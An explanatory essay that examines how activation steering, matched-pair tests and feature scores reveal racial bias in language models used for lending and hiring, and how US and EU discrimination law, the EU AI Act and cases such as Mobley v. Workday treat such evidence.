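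Two other models behaved differently. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering had the most effect on applicants with Black names, and it worked in later layers. When steered, Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving coherent answers, and the combined probability of its two permitted answers fell below 50%. Both models had treated the two groups equally before steering.

Tripathy and Buckmann also made placebo vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group. These had much less effect on decisions, which suggests that changing a name is not enough by itself to produce the race vector's effect. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter than the race vector, so the same multiplier gave a much smaller push, and the paper does not mention rescaling them. A fairer control would use placebo or random vectors of the same length as the race vector.

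The search with sparse autoencoders mentioned in the previous section failed, so it is unclear what the vector contained. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that an autoencoder with about 16,000 features is too small to isolate it.

### Further than any applicant could go

The race vector is the average change in the model's activations from replacing a white name with a Black one. Multiplying it by 40 makes it about 40% as large as the activations themselves.

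If the rest of the model were linear, a race vector $\mu$ that made no difference at its natural size would make none at 40 times that size. The margin is the model's preference for approval over denial, and the model approves when it is positive. In a linear model, the average difference in margin within matched pairs equals the effect of adding $\mu$ once, and adding $40\mu$ has 40 times that effect. The study found no significant difference in margins between the groups, but names may have a tiny effect that the multiplier made large. For example, an effect of 0.1 would become 4, enough to reverse an approval with a margin of 3. At its natural size, that effect could change decisions only for applicants whose margins are within 0.1 of zero.

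The other possibility is that the model responds to extreme values in a way that it never responds to real ones. Suppose the race signal $r$ is −0.5 for white names and 0.5 for Black names, and the margin is

$$c - \max(0,\ r - 3)$$

where $c$ depends only on the applicant's finances. This model treats every real applicant without regard to race, because $r$ never gets near 3. Now take a white applicant with $c = 2$, whom the model approves. Adding 40 to $r$ makes the margin −34.5, so the model denies the loan. Subtracting 40 changes nothing. No push in either direction turns a denial into an approval, and a placebo vector one-twentieth as long has no effect at all. The toy model thus reproduces equal approval rates, reversals in one direction only and a failed placebo, although race never affects anybody's mortgage.

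Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even a modest change to a model's activations can reverse its decision by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. This happened for one of the inputs to a small network they built, when they added the average difference between two classes once. The reversal disappeared when they moved the activations back among natural ones. They also tested three common ways of editing activations in real models, and each produced activations unlike the models' natural ones. They stress that this does not invalidate every such experiment, because some unnatural activations don't affect the result being tested.

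The problem could be worse in another of the mortgage experiments, where Tripathy and Buckmann took race vectors from late layers and added them at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a multiplier of 10 was enough to reverse every approval. They take this as evidence that the late layers contain a strong signal about race rather than noise. But race vectors in late layers are much longer, and they again mention no rescaling, so the change to the activations may have been larger than the smaller multiplier suggests.

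A direction can change a model's decisions without explaining how it ordinarily makes them, as a study by Fuentes and Mueller shows. They derived a direction for expertise by comparing sentences in which people describe themselves as experts or beginners. When they steered Llama 3 8B towards "beginner", the share of candidates it would hire fell from 95.3% to 41.2%. But without steering, rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones.

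Karvonen and Marks's correction is less prone to this problem because, on average, it moves an applicant's activations only half the distance between the groups. For steering, an auditor could report the smallest multiplier that changes any decisions and compare it with the variation among real applicants. Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, which can take them away from anything the model naturally produces. An auditor could instead use the method described in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which follows the curved surface on which natural activations lie.

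### Whether fair outputs are enough

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs are not sufficient for safety, and that auditors should also test a model's internals. Their steering results do not show that the model is unfair under either fairness through awareness or counterfactual fairness, because both definitions concern the system the lender actually uses. Adding a vector at layer 24 creates a different system, and applicants cannot make that change through what they enter on a form.

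The output test does not prove that the model is fair, either. Each of the 22 pairs with different decisions violates fairness through awareness. Because these violations hardly favour either race, they are arbitrary treatment rather than discrimination against a group. Matched pairs also cannot show whether the model is counterfactually fair.

A better defence of the conclusion is that equal approval rates under one prompt do not guarantee equal rates under another, as the hiring tests with added company details showed. Lenders change their prompts, and a model that still encodes race could discriminate when they do.

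The expertise scores that Fuentes and Mueller measured suggest one way this could happen. In the hiring test, the scores differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The score differences may have been too small to matter, or another influence of race or gender may have cancelled them out, much as race cancels part of the preference for red in the fair insurance model. Such a balance could fail in a new setting, and an output test in the old setting would not reveal this risk.

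Steering is a useful warning, though, only if its results predict which models discriminate under new prompts, and nobody has shown that they do. Tripathy and Buckmann leave the link between hidden bias and vulnerability to future research. They found that a push towards the Black average led Gemma 3 12B to deny mortgages, but the same model favoured Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring prompts. The tasks are different, so both findings could be correct, but someone relying on the steering result would have expected the hiring bias to go the other way.

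A lender can look for such gaps without access to activations by running matched applications through each prompt it plans to use. If a gap appears, moving the activations to the midpoint along the race direction can help show whether the gap depends on race, provided that the same edit along a random direction leaves the gap in place.

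## What discrimination law accepts as proof

A lender can run all of these tests on its own model, but an applicant it has refused usually has only a rejection letter and must build a case that meets a legal definition of discrimination. American and European law each have two main definitions, and different facts about a model matter under each definition.

### Treatment and impact in the United States

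Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people worse "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, by employers. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained that a characteristic is a cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. A matched pair tests almost exactly this. Under a 1991 amendment, a claimant can also succeed by showing that the characteristic was one motivating factor among several.

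To find intent, courts generally look for a discriminatory motive or a rule that openly sorts people by a protected characteristic. A model has no motives, so a claimant has to connect its behaviour to something people did, such as giving it race as an input or continuing to use it after tests revealed a bias.

A disparate impact claim requires no proof of motive. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a gap in outcomes between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the claimant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. If the claimant cannot separate the parts of a decision process, Title VII lets her challenge the whole process as one practice, which helps when nobody can explain how a model combines its inputs.

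Feature scores may be most useful for finding a less discriminatory alternative. An expert who uses them to trace a gap to postcodes can retrain the model without postcodes and measure how much accuracy it loses. However, Sharma describes an argument that lenders may reject a less accurate alternative because it fails to meet their business objective. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst warn that a model may satisfy business necessity simply because it predicts well.

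### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

Under EU law, direct discrimination does not require intent, and an employer can justify it only under narrow exceptions, not just by citing a legitimate aim. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused for that reason.

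The EU's equality directives also reduce what a claimant has to prove. She must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average, under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice ruled that in such cases the employer has to prove that its system does not discriminate. The same reasoning could help someone challenge an opaque model whose outcomes clearly differ between groups.

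| Claim | What the claimant shows | Useful facts about a model |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Worse treatment because of the characteristic, usually with intent | Race among the inputs, matched pairs with different decisions, a proxy chosen on purpose |
| US disparate impact | A practice that causes a gap | The gap, the features behind it, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap |
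| EU direct discrimination | Facts that suggest worse treatment on grounds of the characteristic | Matched pairs, or a criterion that only one group can meet |
| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage | The gap, and how much the rule contributes to a legitimate aim |

An activation probe is missing from the table because showing that a model encodes race satisfies none of these tests.

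### Whether a proxy counts as treatment because of race

In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before ten years of service would have earned him a pension. The US Supreme Court held that deciding by years of service is not the same as deciding by age, even though the two are correlated. But it left open whether an employer breaks the law by targeting people close to a pension because it assumes they are old. On this reasoning, a lender that picks postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants treats them differently because of race, but the same may not be true of a lender whose model learned to use postcodes without the lender choosing them.

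Scholars disagree about such accidental proxies. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), Prince and Schwarcz classify proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact, in which a neutral criterion is useful partly because it correlates with a protected characteristic. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that British and European lawyers are too quick to call algorithmic bias indirect, and that some of it meets the definition of direct discrimination. The classification matters because a business can justify indirect discrimination much more easily than direct discrimination.

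American lenders already treat proxies as a disparate-treatment risk, according to Sharma. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. But practitioners complain that regulators haven't given them concrete guidance on how strong a proxy has to be.

Suppose a hiring model favours alumni of one college, and the preference disappears when an expert removes a direction associated with race from the model's activations. This is arguably disparate treatment, because the college affected the decision through what it revealed about race, which makes race a cause in the *Bostock* sense. The argument against is that the employer never knew about the direction and had no discriminatory motive, and that the direction may also carry information about class or region. *Bostock* does not settle the question, because the employers in that case knew the characteristic and acted on it themselves.

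A defendant could fairly dismiss an effect that appears only when an edit scales the race vector to forty times its natural size, but would find it harder to dismiss one that appears with the midpoint correction.

### Corrections that use the protected characteristic

The fair insurance model in the red car example subtracts an amount based on the driver's race. An employer that scored applicants this way would probably break American law, because Title VII forbids adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, based on race or sex.

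Discarding a test's results because of racial disparities can itself be illegal. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the people who had passed. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

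A correction made while building a model may be safer, though the law on this is unsettled. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim argues that considering race to remove a model's bias is not automatically disparate treatment. The midpoint correction supports her argument, since it applies one formula to everyone and doesn't require an applicant's race as an input. A critic could cite *Ricci* and answer that the developer still changed the results because of race.

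Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the Federal Trade Commission's argument that disparate impact liability effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race. This argument is strongest against quotas and separate cut-offs for different racial groups, and weaker where a company can close a gap by dropping a feature that adds little accuracy.

White and male applicants can bring these claims too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that required members of majority groups to provide extra evidence. Recent hiring tests mostly found that models favoured Black and female candidates, so white men might have the better evidence against some of these systems.

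### The federal retreat and the rules that remain

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, closed its pending disparate-impact charges that September. By October 2026 it was preparing to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers check their hiring for unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

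In employment, the retreat changes who enforces the law more than what the law requires. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue, but they have lost the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records.

Lending law has changed more. The credit act does not explicitly mention disparate impact, and lenders had faced that standard largely through the federal rule that the CFPB rewrote in 2026. If the new rule stands, someone refused by the postcode model would need evidence that the lender chose postcodes because of race. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that the October lawsuit is the second against the change. Rouzer writes that the suit challenges the removal or narrowing of three protections.

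Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence, and require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

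New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. Like other comparisons of outcomes, the audit cannot show what a tool relied on.

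### Explanation and sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives a right to explanation to people affected by certain high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and university admissions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that made it. The article does not require feature scores or access to the model.

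It is not yet clear how useful the right is. The act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone this article. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market before then will generally fall under the act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, as European Parliament Research explains in *AI Act* (2025).

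European data protection law already provides something similar. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a formula alone did not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a direct test of one feature.

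The amended AI Act also makes bias testing easier for companies. Data protection law restricts the use of information on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. The original act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process the restricted data to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this provision. Article 4a replaced it in summer 2026 and extends the permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI.

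Under Article 4a, a company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It may not let other parties access the data, which could prevent an outside researcher from checking the result. Matched pairs and race directions derived from invented texts avoid this problem because they don't require data on any real person's race. Article 4a gives permission only under data protection law, so a correction that treats applicants differently by race must still satisfy the equality directives.

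Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can ask the authorities supervising AI systems for documentation kept under the EU AI Act. If the documentation is not enough, they can ask those authorities to arrange technical tests of a high-risk system. A rejected applicant cannot make these requests, but could complain to one of the public bodies.

### Who had the evidence in *Mobley v. Workday*

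Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. In 2025 it preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

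Proving an outcome gap requires records of who applied, which group they belonged to and what the software recommended. According to an order by the federal district court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Mobley asked for data on the group membership of people in Workday's bias evaluations, and Workday replied that "no such data exists". He also asked for Workday's internal audits, records of applicants to several companies, and documents on how its services worked and were developed.

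The court ruled on the main requests in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe the outcome:

| Evidence | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Workday may withhold it | Its lawyers selected the data, and the tests served to provide legal advice |
| Records of applicants to Workday's customers | Workday need not produce them | It has no legal right to obtain them from customers on demand |
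| Workday's own workforce and contractor compliance reports | Workday must produce them | It uses the same tools, so the reports bear on what it knew about possible gaps |

Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the applicant records from Workday. The court encouraged the parties to find a solution.

The compliance reports may help show what Workday knew, but figures about its own workforce cannot establish how the software treated applicants to other companies. The ruling on bias tests could have a wider effect. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of such tests to keep the results private. Workday kept this protection even though it had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet. But a company that relied on test results as a defence in court would probably have to disclose them.

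No one in these accounts asked for the model's parameters or for permission to run it on invented applicants. American procedure lets a party ask to inspect and test things its opponent controls, and an obvious test would be to run matched applications through the model. A judge could still refuse or limit the test because of its cost or to protect trade secrets.

Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that in June 2026 the court let the plaintiffs add allegations of proxy discrimination to an existing disability claim but struck out a new theory about race. The court had not given them permission to add that theory, so it did not decide whether proxies amount to disparate treatment.

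### What courts and regulators have relied on

No court or regulator appears to have relied on heatmaps, feature scores or activations to find discrimination in a published decision. Such evidence may exist in confidential settlements or sealed expert reports. The best-known cases have depended on simpler facts.

In one American case, an applicant rejected by the tutoring company iTutorGroup in effect created a matched pair by applying again with a later date of birth, and got an interview. The EEOC alleged that the company's software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

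In 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The allegation was about a known input and its effects, which investigators could identify without interpreting the model's internals.

European decisions have also relied on the effects of algorithms. In 2020, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system for ranking couriers discriminated indirectly because it penalised missed shifts without distinguishing strikes from other absences. The company had not fully explained the algorithm, but the court could judge the rule by its effect. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated indirectly by sex, after tests showed that Facebook displayed advertisements for receptionist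 jobs mostly to women and for mechanic jobs mostly to men.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and some lenders derive those reasons from feature scores. But a rejection letter that cites low income does not show whether the model would have approved someone of another race with the same income.

An expert who offered interpretability evidence in an American federal court would have to show that the method was reliable and suited to the question. The defence could point to the false alarms and missed faults that researchers have found with heatmaps and feature scores. Evidence from editing a model's activations would be easier to justify if matched applications showed the same bias and a random edit of the same size did not remove that bias.
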